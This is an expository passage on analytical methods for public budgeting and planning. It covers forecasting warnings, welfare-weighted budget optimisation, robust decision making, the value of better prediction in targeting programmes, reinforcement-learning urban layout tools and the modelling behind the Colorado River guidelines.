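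False alarms also take up staff time. The Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, found in *L'intelligence artificielle dans les politiques publiques* (2024) that AI could add to officials' workload by detecting more cases for them to handle and by producing wrong answers for them to correct. The report's list of the finance ministry's AI systems from 2018 to 2023 includes a tool that predicts company failures, but it describes none as predicting trouble in municipalities.

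The court also checked the ministry's forecasts of what AI would save. Five systems were supposed to save €46.6 million a year by 2022 but saved a little over €20 million. The court attributed the gap to incomplete monitoring and sometimes optimistic budget assumptions.

### When people respond to a policy or a forecast

In the invented country, household D earns 51,000 and loses its whole child benefit. If it earned 1,000 less, it would lose 800 in take-home pay, with tax at 20 per cent, but receive 3,000 for its two children. Many people in that position would work slightly fewer hours. If all 500 households did so, the government would pay them 1.5 million instead of nothing and collect 100,000 less in tax. The reform would then cost 2.6 million, compared with 1 million in the static calculation.

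No model could have learned this from the old records, because under the old rules nobody had a reason to keep their income below 50,000. The economist Robert Lucas made the general argument, now called the Lucas critique, in 1976. Patterns in past data partly reflect how people responded to the policies of the time, so when a government changes a policy, people respond differently and the old patterns may no longer hold.

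Since more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, analysts do better to study how people responded to an earlier reform that created a similar threshold and build that response into the model. The estimate is less reliable the more the two reforms differ. The critique matters less for small adjustments. A 2 per cent rise in a benefit that everyone already receives gives few people a reason to change their working hours, so a static estimate will probably be close.

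For larger reforms, the two approaches can differ on who loses. One US proposal would end income tax on Social Security benefits, which are mainly state pensions. A static calculation shows no losers, because nobody's tax goes up. PolicyEngine's *Integrating Economic Uprating with Demographic Reweighting* summarises a lifetime analysis by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group. The analysis found that the gains would go mainly to high-income households in or near retirement, while everyone under 30 and all future generations would lose because the policy would lower wages and raise federal debt. Static figures are the right ones for next year's tax bills, but a legislator who sees only those figures won't see the projected losses to younger people.

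A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If the French agency flags a town, sends advisers and the town recovers, the records will make the warning look like a false alarm. A new model trained on those records may then rate such towns as safe and not flag them. The agency can limit this by recording what help each town received, and by comparing towns just above the cut-off with towns just below it.

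A warning can also cause the trouble it predicts. Banks that learned a town was on the list might charge it more for loans, pushing it into financial trouble. The French list is internal to the administration, which reduces this risk.

When money depends on a forecast, people have a reason to influence it. Berger and colleagues proposed excusing every authority on the warning list, along with those listed in the previous three years, from a contribution towards repairing the public finances, because these places could least afford to pay. But debt is one of the criteria, so a council near the threshold would have had a financial reason to delay repaying its loans. The model had learned its patterns from councils with no such reason, so those patterns would then have become less reliable.

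### Looking for the conditions under which a plan fails

Officials often have to commit money before anyone can tell which forecast is right. In that case, they can compare their options under several scenarios, each a consistent set of assumptions about the future. These assumptions can easily conflict when different teams prepare different parts of a budget. For example, one team in a ministry might assume a growing population when it forecasts tax revenue, while another assumes a static one when it forecasts demand for schools.

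A town, for example, could build one large school now or build a smaller one and extend it in stages. The table shows the net benefit of each plan, in millions, under three scenarios for growth in pupil numbers.

| Plan | Low growth | Medium growth | High growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large school | −10 | 20 | 40 |
| Staged building | 5 | 15 | 30 |

Three scenarios may miss the point at which a plan stops working. Robust decision making tests each plan against hundreds or thousands of futures. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the method, and planners have since used it on the Colorado River. Analysts list what could vary, such as pupil numbers, building costs and teachers' pay, and set a range for each. They draw many combinations from those ranges and calculate how each plan performs under every one. Then they look for the conditions that the failures have in common.

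Because only pupil growth varies, the search can be done by hand. Suppose low growth means no increase in pupils, medium growth means 3 per cent a year, and the benefits change evenly between the two. The large school then loses money if growth is below 1 per cent, and does worse than staged building if growth is below 2.25 per cent. The council now has to judge whether growth will stay above 2.25 per cent, rather than agree on a forecast, and it can check each autumn's enrolment to see whether that still looks likely.

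The search may also suggest a better plan. The council might buy enough land for the large school, build the first half, and decide in advance what enrolment would justify building the rest. Analysts would then test the new plan against the same futures, since holding empty land also costs money.

The share of futures in which the large school fails depends on the ranges the analysts chose, so failing in 300 of 1,000 futures does not mean it has a 30 per cent chance of failing. More runs will not reveal a danger that is missing from the model, such as a rival school opening across the road. Someone also has to define failure before the search begins. A treasurer might define it as losing money, while parents might care more about whether any child is left without a place. Each definition can lead to a different list of dangerous conditions.

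### Choosing a rule for the school

Suppose the council's analysts put the chances of low, medium and high growth at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The average benefit of each plan is then:

large school: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 = 20

staged building: 0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 30 = 17.5

Under this rule, the large school is the better choice. Another rule compares plans by regret, the gap between what a plan delivers and what the best plan would have delivered in the same future. With low growth, the large school loses 10 million when staged building would have gained 5 million, so its regret is 15 million. Staged building has its largest regret, 10 million, with high growth, when it delivers 30 million instead of 40 million. A council that wants to keep its largest regret as small as possible will therefore build in stages.

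Planning for the average outcome makes most sense when a government makes many similar decisions, because gains in one place can offset losses in another. A national ministry that builds 500 schools can spread its risk this way, unless a fall in the birth rate affects all of them at once. A town that builds one school in a generation has no other schools whose gains could offset a loss.

The average also relies on the chances being about right, though in this case there is some room for error. If the chance of low growth rises while medium and high growth keep their relative chances, the large school has the higher average until the chance of low growth reaches about 31 per cent. Councillors who are sure the chance is nearer 20 per cent can use the average with some confidence. If the analysts' estimates range from 15 to 40 per cent, the average does not clearly favour one option.

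Comparing plans by regret doesn't require estimating probabilities, which helps when nobody trusts the estimates. But it gives unlikely outcomes as much weight as likely ones, and the result depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose an architect adds a very large school, with net benefits of −40, 10 and 50. It is a poor plan by either rule, with an average of 12 and a worst regret of 45. But it raises the best possible result under high growth to 50, so the worst regret of staged building becomes 20, while that of the original large school stays at 15. Adding a third plan that the council would not build therefore leads it to choose the original large school.

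Analysts can work out all of these figures, but how much risk the town should take with its money is a judgement for the councillors. Ideally, they would make it before seeing which plan each rule favours, because otherwise they could pick the rule that favours the school they already wanted.

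## Turning scenarios into a recommended division of the budget

A health ministry dividing 10 million among several programmes can't compare its options one by one, as the council in the school example could, because it can move any sum between them and the possible divisions are endless. An optimisation program can search these divisions, but its users first have to specify which amounts it may change, what counts as success, how much money there is, and which commitments the government cannot break.

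### Writing the problem down

The amounts are the spending variables, one for each programme. The measure of success is the objective function, which usually adds up the benefits of all the programmes after multiplying each by a welfare weight. Legal commitments such as pensions, debt interest and signed contracts enter as minimum amounts. They take up much of most budgets, so the program often has only a modest remainder to divide. For three programmes, with spending x₁, x₂ and x₃, the problem is:

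maximise: w₁ × benefit₁(x₁) + w₂ × benefit₂(x₂) + w₃ × benefit₃(x₃)

subject to: x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ budget, with each x at or above its legal minimum

The benefit of a programme usually rises more slowly as spending grows. The first vaccination teams go to the districts where most people are unprotected, and later teams find fewer people to vaccinate. If each extra million spent on a programme did as much good as the last, the software would allocate all the spare money to whichever programme had the highest return.

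When returns fall as spending rises, the best division of the budget is the one in which the last unit of money yields the same weighted benefit in every programme. Suppose the last million spent on vaccination adds 50 years of healthy life, the last million spent on ambulances adds 80, and ministers value all these years equally. Moving some money from vaccination to ambulances then raises the total. As the money moves, the return on ambulances falls and the return on vaccination rises, and the total stops growing when the two are equal. Returns may still differ for a programme at its legal minimum or maximum, where the limit blocks a transfer that would raise the total.

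### Ten million among three programmes

Suppose the ministry has 10 million to divide among vaccination, cancer screening and a rural ambulance service. Analysts estimate that these programmes would add 300, 200 and 100 years of healthy life, respectively, multiplied by the square root of each programme's spending in millions. Spending 4 million on vaccination would therefore add 600 years.

When the benefit is a × √x, a little extra spending adds benefit at a rate of a / (2√x). The rule requires weight × a / (2√x) to be the same for all three programmes, so each programme's spending must be proportional to (weight × a)². With equal weights, these squares are 9, 4 and 1, and vaccination gets nine fourteenths of the money. If ministers decide that a year of life counts double for people who depend on the rural ambulances, the squares become 9, 4 and 4.

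| Programme | Equal weights: millions | Healthy years | Double rural weight: millions | Healthy years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 6.43 | 761 | 5.29 | 690 |
| Screening | 2.86 | 338 | 2.35 | 307 |
| Rural ambulances | 0.71 | 85 | 2.35 | 153 |
| All three (rounded) | 10 | 1,183 | 10 | 1,150 |

The ambulance service's share more than tripled even though the data stayed the same. People who depend on the service gain about 70 years of healthy life in total, and everyone else loses about 100. Analysts should present the choice to ministers in these terms, because ministers can debate this trade-off much more easily than whether a weight should be 1 or 2.

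The total fell by less than 3 per cent. Even three equal shares would produce 1,095 years, or 93 per cent of the maximum. Totals often change little near the best division, so officials can depart from a recommendation without losing much of the total. A slightly higher total is therefore a weak reason to insist on the program's exact figures.

A legal minimum can also reduce the total number of years gained. If the law requires at least 2 million for ambulances and the weights are equal, the other 8 million goes to vaccination and screening in the ratio 9 to 4. Further spending would then add about 64 years per million in those two programmes but only 35 in the ambulance service. Optimisation software can report this gap, known as a shadow price, so that legislators can see what they give up by keeping the minimum. But if rural years count double, the software gives ambulances more than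 2 million anyway, and the minimum has no effect. The law may be the legislature's way of giving rural years more weight.

Scenarios can shift as much money as ministers' weights can. Suppose the ambulance service's benefit is the square root of spending if the nearest hospital stays open and three times that if it closes, and that the two outcomes are equally likely. The average benefit is then twice the square root of spending, so a program maximising it gives ambulances 2.35 million, the same amount as if ministers had doubled the rural weight. Nobody could tell from the division alone whether it reflects a belief about the hospital or a preference for rural patients.

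The best division also depends on the shape of the benefit curve, for which analysts often have little evidence. If benefits followed 3, 2 and 1 times the logarithm of spending, the best division with equal weights would be 5, 3.33 and 1.67 million, which more than doubles the ambulance money. Yet as spending on the vaccination programme rises from 2 to 6 million, its benefit grows by 311 years on the square-root curve and 330 on the logarithmic one, so analysts could hardly tell the curves apart from a few years of ordinary budget records.

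### Finding the weights behind an existing budget

Analysts can also work backwards from a division of the budget to the weights it implies. If a ministry has always given the three programmes equal amounts and the square-root estimates are right, that division would be best only for somebody who valued a year gained through screening 1.5 times as much, and a year gained through ambulances three times as much, as a year gained through vaccination. An equal split implies weights just as any other division does, even though it may look neutral. The same check works for a division that ministers reached by bargaining or one that a language model proposed.

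Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, studied PROGRESA, a large Mexican anti-poverty programme that ranked households to decide who would receive aid. They used experimental data to estimate how much the aid improved each household's consumption, child health and school attendance, then looked for the welfare weights that would best explain the ranking. Indigenous households were more likely to receive the aid, but they also benefited so much more from it that the ranking was consistent with giving them a welfare weight 11.7 per cent lower than other households.

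The other weights were closer to what one might expect of an anti-poverty programme. Each additional household member raised the weight by 5.7 per cent, and a household head with a high school education lowered it by 32.8 per cent. These values resembled the preferences Mexicans expressed in the researchers' 2021 survey.

Implied weights don't prove what anybody intended, because they depend on which outcomes the researchers include. If an official cared about something missing from the list, such as housing, the weights would misstate that official's preferences. The method also needs a large experiment covering people the programme would normally exclude, so it can be used for few budget lines. Where the data exist, ministers can use it to see a consequence they may not have noticed. Björkegren and colleagues found that a policymaker who cared only about schooling should have put richer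 households first, while one who cared only about health should have put indigenous households first.

### When ministers haven't agreed on the weights

Ministers may disagree about a weight, or have goals with no common unit. Multi-criteria analysis deals with this by scoring each option against each goal, multiplying each score by the goal's weight and adding up the results. Suppose the ministry has three plans and cares about both the total number of healthy years and the number that go to people who depend on rural ambulances.

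| Plan | Ambulance spending, millions | Total healthy years | Rural healthy years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.71 | 1,183 | 85 |
| Double rural weight | 2.35 | 1,150 | 153 |
| Rural guarantee | 3.33 | 1,114 | 183 |

The best plan on each goal scores 100 and the worst scores 0. The double-weight plan scores a little over 50 for total years and about 70 for rural years. If each goal counts for half, it has the highest score, at about 61 points, and the other two plans get 50 each.

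Giving each goal half the weight here treats 69 extra years in total as worth the same as 98 extra rural years, because those are the gaps between the best and worst plans on each goal. Removing the rural guarantee from the list of plans shrinks the gaps to 33 and 68 years, which changes the trade-off between the goals and leaves the two remaining plans tied at 50. Officials cannot interpret a weight without knowing the range it applies to, so they should set the weights after seeing the ranges but before seeing the final scores.

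Adding up scores also lets a strong result on one goal make up for a terrible result on another. A plan that leaves one valley without any ambulance could still get the highest total score. If ministers would never accept that, they should make ambulance cover a minimum requirement.

Another approach is to leave the weights unset and show officials the Pareto frontier, the set of options in which no goal can improve without a loss on another. All three plans in the table are on the frontier. An equal split of the money, which produces 183 rural years and 1,095 in total, falls short of it because the rural guarantee produces as many rural years and nearly 20 more in total. Ministers can therefore reject the equal split without agreeing on how much a rural year is worth.

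Which divisions are on the frontier depends on which goals are listed. The rural guarantee produces fewer years through screening than the equal split does, so if screening were a separate goal, the equal split would be back on the frontier. If each of the three programmes were a separate goal, every division that spent all the money would be on the frontier, which would then rule out none of them. The frontier is most useful when officials disagree about two or three broad goals and can see the trade-offs on one chart.

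A single recommended answer suits a routine decision, such as dividing a grant among 500 districts every year under weights the legislature has already set. Scoring is better for comparing a few distinct proposals on goals as different as noise, cost and travel time, particularly if the government has to publish its reasons. In both cases, an official should see how much a weight would have to change to alter the recommendation.

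### Key's question and Wildavsky's critique

In *The Lack of a Budgetary Theory* (1940), the political scientist V. O. Key asked on what basis a government should give money to one activity instead of another. He called American writing on the subject "singularly arid" because it mostly covered budget procedures and forms. As *A Century of Public Budgeting Reform* recounts, Key concluded that the problem came down to preferences between ends "lacking a common denominator".

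The health ministry could compare its three programmes because they all added years of healthy life. An ambulance service, a border patrol and an orchestra have no such common unit. An analyst who puts them into one objective function has to decide how much the results of each are worth relative to the others.

In the 1960s the US government tried to compare spending options systematically through the planning-programming-budgeting system (PPBS). Robert McNamara introduced it at the Defense Department, and in 1965 President Johnson extended it to most civilian agencies. Agencies had to group spending by purpose instead of by items such as salaries and supplies, compare different ways of achieving each purpose, and project the costs over several years. The government dropped the requirement for civilian agencies in 1971.

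Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist who studied how budgets were really made, was the system's best-known critic. In *PPBS*, Wildavsky (1967) defined pure efficiency as reaching a fixed objective at the lowest cost. But whether an objective is worth pursuing may depend on what it costs. An analyst who finds an objective too expensive and substitutes a more modest one has changed the objective as well as the means, which Wildavsky called mixed efficiency. The analyst is then making a choice that belongs to a politician. A frontier partly meets this objection because it shows officials what each goal would cost before they choose one.

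Wildavsky later made a more practical criticism of budgeting by programme. In a 1978 article quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Has program budgeting failed the world over?* (2020), he argued that it required people to relate causes to consequences in every important area of policy, which was "beyond individual or collective human capacity". He also thought it made mistakes harder to correct. A government can trim a line for supplies fairly easily, but once money and staff are organised around an objective, it can't abandon the objective without abandoning the organisation too.

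Computers have weakened only part of this argument. A laptop can now search more divisions of a budget than McNamara's staff could have examined in their lifetimes, but the difficulty Wildavsky raised was knowing what each programme achieves. An optimisation program takes its benefit curves as given and divides the money just as precisely when those curves are guesses.

Rowen (1970), who worked at RAND, replied on behalf of the analysts in *Assessing the Role of Systematic Decision Making in the Public Sector*. He accepted that budgeting was a partisan struggle among many centres of power, and even considered this a good thing. He also accepted that nobody could make every decision consistent with every other. But he argued that analysis would improve the struggle. He thought each side should produce figures on costs and benefits, and although many would be biased, opponents could answer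 with their own.

Rowen also pointed out that some waste can be identified without a common denominator for comparing programmes. He expected a presidential commission to report that the Post Office wasted about a fifth of its $7 billion budget. A government could try to reduce that waste without deciding whether postal services were more important than medicine. He thought analysis would be most useful where the public couldn't easily judge a service, where several agencies shared responsibility, and where people did not yet understand what produced results but could find out. He expected it to be less useful for programmes that existed mainly to transfer income, because their beneficiaries had bargained for them over many years.

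This is a good reply to the charge that analysis must replace politics, but it depends on opponents having analysts of their own. If only the finance ministry can run the model, other ministries and the legislature can't produce a rival estimate. Rowen himself noted that the ability to command data brings power, and that some bureaucrats avoid collecting data so that nobody can ask them for it. The reply also leaves Key's question largely unanswered. Competing analyses can expose a false claim about what an ambulance service achieves, but people who accept the same facts and value different things will still have to settle their disagreement by bargaining or a vote.

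### Whether better prediction is worth buying

A government can also spend money on finding the right recipients. A school system, for example, might pay for a more accurate model of which students are likely to drop out, or it might keep its current model and spend the same money on more counsellors so that it can help more students.

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. It used more than 40 characteristics of students, schools and districts to estimate each middle school student's chance of graduating on time, and put about 11 per cent of students in a high-risk group for schools to look at first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) followed roughly 215,000 students and found that the system was good at sorting them by risk. Nearly 97 per cent of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared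 with fewer than 70 per cent of the high-risk group.

The order was less reliable across racial groups. Among students with a true graduation rate of 80 per cent, White students had scores of around 0.35 and non-White students closer to 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the White students first, although both groups needed help equally.

It is less clear whether the system helped anybody graduate. The researchers compared students just above and just below the cut-off for the high-risk label, who were otherwise very similar. The label appeared to raise the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points, which would be a valuable gain. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 2-point fall to a 12-point rise, so there may have been no gain at all.

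Perdomo and colleagues then tested whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as budgets, average test scores and local incomes. Among the 11 per cent of students that each model rated most at risk, 61 per cent of those chosen with individual data graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent of those chosen without it.

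The researchers argue that this difference hardly matters. Help that adds 5 percentage points to a student's chance of graduating has its full effect unless that chance is already above 95 per cent, and the school-based model selected no such students. It also needs much less personal data and points to remedies for whole schools, such as smaller classes. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools produce 10 per cent of its dropouts. Juan Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that targeting schools was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

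That conclusion assumes that help raises every student's chance of graduating on time by the same number of percentage points. Suppose instead that one in eight of the students who would otherwise fail to graduate on time do so because of the help. The on-time graduation rate would then rise by 4.9 points in the group chosen with individual data and 4 points in the group chosen by school, so using individual scores would make the same spending about a fifth more effective. The researchers found no sign that the effect differed much between groups of students, but their estimates were too imprecise to be sure. They also acknowledge that school-based targeting misses struggling students in good schools.

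Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, turned the choice into a calculation. The prediction-access ratio divides the gain from serving slightly more people by the gain from predicting slightly better. In a simple model where the benefits of help follow a bell curve, it is:

prediction-access ratio = √(share of variation the model explains) / share of people served

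If the model explains 25 per cent of the variation in how much people benefit, and the programme serves 5 per cent of the population, the ratio is √0.25 / 0.05, or 10. The government should then expand the programme rather than improve the model, unless a small expansion costs more than ten times as much as a small improvement in prediction. When places are scarce, most people just below the cut-off would benefit almost as much as those just above it, so an extra place does more good than a more accurate ranking. The result assumes that the help rarely harms anyone and that officials know what each step costs. It would be a poor guide for an invasive medical test, where better prediction also spares people the test would hurt.

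Many programmes aim to find the people in greatest need, who may not be those who would benefit most. For that goal, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, found that better prediction is most valuable when a model explains almost none or almost all of the variation. Most public systems operate between these extremes, where a small increase in the number of people screened usually achieves more than an equal increase in the share of variation explained.

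They tested this on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. Their model explained 15 per cent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical for predictions of this kind. About 15 per cent of unemployment spells lasted more than a year. To reach three-quarters of the people at high risk, an employment office would have to screen about 40 per cent of jobseekers. For every 100,000 jobseekers, it would hold 40,000 interviews to find about 11,250 of the 15,000 at risk. The office can compare the cost of those interviews with the cost of a better model.

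A much simpler model, a decision tree with four levels of questions that fits on one sheet of paper, found only 1 to 8 per cent fewer of the people at risk than the complex model. An office could make up the difference with some extra interviews, and its caseworkers could explain the tree to a jobseeker.

The rule for dividing the health budget applies here too. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) treat data, programme places and the quality of help as things a government buys from one budget. They show that the last unit of money spent on each should do equal good, unless one of them is at its limit. They provide software for estimating this from a programme's own records, because they think no general theory can determine which investment will matter most. They cite research on preventing evictions in which outreach to individuals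 did substantially better than outreach to neighbourhoods, the reverse of what Wisconsin's figures suggest.

Inequality between places may explain some of the difference. An official who knows only which school a student attends has most of the information they need if one school graduates 60 per cent of its students and another 95 per cent, but none of it if both graduate 80 per cent. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a model by Shirali and colleagues in which choosing individuals beats choosing whole places only when inequality between places is low and the budget is high. Waiting for more observations makes predictions more accurate, but *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) shows that it can leave people worse off overall, since some will have dropped out or lost their homes before help arrives.

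According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin ran the system until 2023 without prescribing how schools should act on the risk scores or systematically recording what they did for the students. The state therefore had more than a decade of scores but could not compare tutoring with counselling, or estimate how much either would achieve with another million dollars.

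## Planning land, buildings and water with models

A road or a fire station usually stays where it is for decades, while a government can change a grant formula next year. Planners therefore want to see how a place might develop before they commit. Some models project how a town will grow under given rules, and newer software proposes layouts.

### How a land-use model works

Many land-use models divide a map into small squares, called cells, and record how each one is used, such as for farmland, housing or a nature reserve. Transition rules give the chance that a cell changes use in a year. In one invented model, a farmland cell has a 2 per cent chance of becoming housing, plus 3 percentage points for each built-up cell among its eight neighbours, while a cell in a nature reserve never changes. A farmland cell with four built-up neighbours therefore has a 14 per cent chance. The program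 draws a random number for every cell, updates the map and moves on to the next year. Because the results vary between runs, planners run the model hundreds of times and count how often each cell becomes housing.

The numbers in the rules come from calibration. Analysts start the model from an old map, say from 2000, run it to 2020, and adjust the numbers until the result matches the real 2020 map as closely as possible. They should then test the model on a period they didn't use for calibration. To make a projection, they start from today's map and change something the government controls, such as the route of a ring road.

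Other models simulate households, firms and developers, called agents, which choose where to live, work or build. These models can show side effects that simple cell-based models miss, such as higher house prices in one valley when the next is protected. But they need much more data, including how people weigh rent against a longer commute.

A land-change model can be right about most of a map and still predict change poorly. Suppose houses spread to 500 of a map's 10,000 cells. A model that predicts 500 new housing cells and gets 200 right has missed 300 cells and wrongly filled another 300. It is still right about 94 per cent of the map, but a prediction of no growth would be right about 95 per cent. In 2008, the geographer Robert Gilmore Pontius and colleagues checked 13 applications of land-change models and found that 12 contained more error than correctly predicted change. An official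 should therefore ask what share of the changes a model got right.

A projection, like the warnings about French towns, can come true because people act on it. For example, a council may lay sewers where the model predicts new houses, and developers then build there.

A digital twin is a continually updated model of a city. It usually combines a three-dimensional map of buildings with frequent data such as traffic, energy use and water levels. Singapore and Helsinki have built well-known examples. A twin starts from something close to the present city, while an ordinary land-use model may start from a map several years old. This helps with questions about the near future, such as which streets will flood if a pump fails tonight. It helps less with predicting where people will want to live in 2045, because fresh sensor data doesn't make the model's assumptions about people's behaviour much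 more reliable.

### Software that learns to lay out a neighbourhood

In *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained software to draw up plans for urban communities. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program makes choices, receives a score and gradually learns to favour the choices that lead to higher scores.

At each step, the program works from a description of the plan so far, called the state. The state includes a network linking every plot, road segment and junction to whatever it touches, the type of facility to place next, and running totals of the land already used. The program's action is to choose a location by picking a vacant plot and a junction on its edge. The researchers fixed the order of facilities in advance, starting with hospitals and schools and ending with offices, shops and open space,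 and wrote rules for the size and shape of each plot. Even within these limits, there can be 4,000 possible placements at each of 100 steps in a neighbourhood, far too many combinations to check one by one. In a second stage, the program turns boundaries between plots into roads, one at a time.

The program receives its score, or reward, only at the end of each stage. For land use it is:

reward = α × service + ecology

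The service score is the share of five services (education, medical care, work, shopping and entertainment) that a residential zone has within 500 metres, averaged across all residential zones. A zone with a school, a clinic and shops nearby, but no offices or recreation, scores 0.6. The ecology score is the share of residential land within 300 metres of a park or open space. In the second stage, the reward is higher for dense, well-connected roads without dead ends.

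The number α works like a welfare weight. The researchers set it at 2 for a neighbourhood designed around services and at 0.5 for a green one, and also changed the required numbers of facilities and parks. The service-oriented plan scored 0.71 for service and 0.60 for ecology, while the green plan scored 0.43 and 0.89, so which neighbourhood is better depends on what its residents want.

The formula also leaves out things that residents would notice. It measures distance in a straight line, so a school across a railway counts as near even if the only bridge is a kilometre away. It treats that school as available no matter how few places it has. It averages over residential zones without weighting them by population, so a zone with 200 residents counts as much as one with 5,000.

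Zheng and colleagues gave eight experienced urban planners the same task as the software in two Beijing neighbourhoods, Huilongguan and Dahongmen, each covering about four square kilometres. The roads and homes stayed where they were, and the planners had to place everything else. The software beat all eight planners on both measures in both neighbourhoods. In Dahongmen it scored about 14 per cent higher than the best planner on service and 15 per cent higher on ecology. But this comparison favoured the software, which had been trained to raise these two scores on more than a million plans.

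One hundred designers with postgraduate training voted on ten pairs of plans, without knowing which plan in each pair came from people and which from the software. In Huilongguan, the software's plans won two pairs clearly, with 76 and 85 votes. In Dahongmen, neither side got more than 57 votes in any pair. Higher scores on the formula therefore did not reliably produce plans that professionals preferred.

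The number of facilities may matter more than their exact positions. In Huilongguan, about 30 per cent of residential blocks were close enough to services under a plan with two facilities of each type, compared with about 55 per cent under a plan with four. Going from four to eight added less. A council largely decides this number when it sets its budget, and the software uses it as a fixed input.

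Zheng and colleagues propose dividing the work between people and software. Planners sketch a concept, such as a recreation centre at one spot or a band of offices along a street. The software fills in the layout, with an extra reward for following the sketch, and planners then adjust and evaluate the result. In Dahongmen, this arrangement improved service by 12.3 per cent and ecology by 5 per cent compared with planners working alone. The software took less than a second to produce a plan that would take a person 50 to 100 minutes, not counting about two days of training.

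Planners would have a lot to correct in the software's plans. In most experiments the researchers ignored hundreds of ordinary planning rules, and they acknowledge that real plans must also deal with land ownership, rights of way and gentrification. They report that the software can follow practical rules without losing efficiency, and they suggest connecting it to a digital twin so that simulated traffic could affect the score. *Transit-Oriented Land Use Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out that the model places land uses without deciding how densely to build, and that it doesn't consider public transport capacity or whether development is feasible on built-up land around stations.

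Newer systems add language models. In *Intelli-Planner* (2026), a language model recommends a use for an area at each step, based on the planning goal and the current layout, and these recommendations guide the reinforcement learning. The paper tests the system on neighbourhoods in Beijing, Chicago and Madrid and compares its plans with the real layouts. *CityPlanner* (2026) trains a small language model as a planning agent. Its test set has 5,670 tasks based on maps of Chinese cities. In each task, the agent allocates land, builds roads or places stations, and a separate program scores the plan.

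All of these tests took place on maps. Real street layouts make the tasks more realistic, but the tests did not account for landowners who might refuse to sell, and nobody built the plans to see whether residents would walk to the clinic. The blind test in Beijing comes closest to an outside check, but it only measured which plans designers preferred on paper.

### Sharing the Colorado River

The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs federal dams in the American West, has used models for a decision that officials did have to carry out. According to its *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people in seven states and Mexico. Drought has drained the river's two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and, downstream, Lake Mead, to historically low levels, and the rules for running them were due to expire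 in 2026. Officials had to decide how much water to release from Powell each year and how far to cut deliveries to Arizona, California and Nevada when the lakes were low.

From December 2023 to March 2026, anyone could use a public website to design a set of rules, such as how much water to release at different lake levels. The Bureau of Reclamation developed the site with the University of Colorado and a company called Virga Labs. It ran each user's rules through the bureau's own river model to show where they worked and where they failed. One aim, according to *Post-2026 Web Tool Overview* (2023), was to let everyone explore strategies "on an equal basis". The site partly answers the objection, raised against Rowen's defence of analysis, that opponents need analysts of their own.

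People entered more than 500 strategies. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Description of Alternatives* (2026) notes that the bureau did not count them as formal input, but used insights from them when it drew up its own alternatives. The document does not link any alternative to any strategy from the site, so the public's influence is hard to trace. Some other contributions are easier to trace, since one alternative draws on a proposal from conservation groups and another on ideas from tribes and federal agencies.

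For the final analysis, modellers used the RiverWare software to simulate each alternative with 400 different sequences of river flow (RiverWare, 2026). This is a form of the robust decision making that the town council used for its school. The bureau grouped the results by how dry the next ten years might be.

In the driest group, the river carries less than 10 million acre-feet a year, compared with a recent average of 12.1 million. An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres. The table shows, in acre-feet, the largest yearly cut each plan allows, including the bureau's assumptions about deliveries to Mexico. The last column shows how often Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet, ten feet above the level at which its dam can no longer generate electricity.

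| Plan | Largest yearly cut, million acre-feet | Months with Powell above 3,500 feet, driest futures |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 20% |
| Supply Driven | 2.1 | 35% |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 72% |
| Preferred Alternative, as modelled | 3.6 | 62% |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 87% |

Plans with larger cuts mostly protect Lake Mead better. Enhanced Coordination is an exception, as it does better than the preferred plan even though its maximum cut is smaller, probably because it releases less water from Lake Powell. Even under the three most protective plans, Lake Mead falls below 975 feet, a level the bureau uses as a safety margin, in 49 to 59 per cent of months in these futures.

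The bureau published a draft in January 2026 without choosing a plan, because it still hoped that the seven states would agree. They didn't, and in the spring it developed the Preferred Alternative. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the decision on 21 August, according to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026). The decision sets limits for ten years, instead of the fixed rules for about 20 years that the government had first intended, and leaves officials to issue detailed guidelines within those limits, normally every two years. Releases from Powell can range from 5 to 12 million acre-feet a year, and cuts to the three downstream states can reach 3 million.

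The limits set in the decision followed the analysis fairly closely. Early modelling had also led the bureau to reject proposals that the upstream and downstream states submitted separately. The analysis continues to constrain officials after the decision is signed, because the government must carry out any further environmental analysis the law requires if later guidelines would have effects outside the range it has analysed.

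Modelling also gave the bureau a reason to prefer its own plan. In futures about as dry as the driest decade on record, the plan protected both lakes nearly as well as the most protective alternatives, with average cuts similar to those of the Supply Driven plan. The bureau concluded that its plan "appropriately balances" the competing interests. That conclusion also depends on a value judgement, because someone more worried about the driest futures could reasonably choose Maximum Operational Flexibility and accept larger cuts.

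Negotiation mattered more in deciding who would lose water. For 2027 and 2028, the bureau modelled a proposal from the three downstream states. Under that proposal, if total cuts reach 1.5 million acre-feet, Arizona would lose 760,000, California 440,000, Nevada 50,000 and Mexico 250,000. For later years it modelled the legal order of priority, under which Arizona would lose about 1.16 million of the same total and California nothing. The model could calculate the effects of either division, but California's cut under the proposal depended on its agreement.

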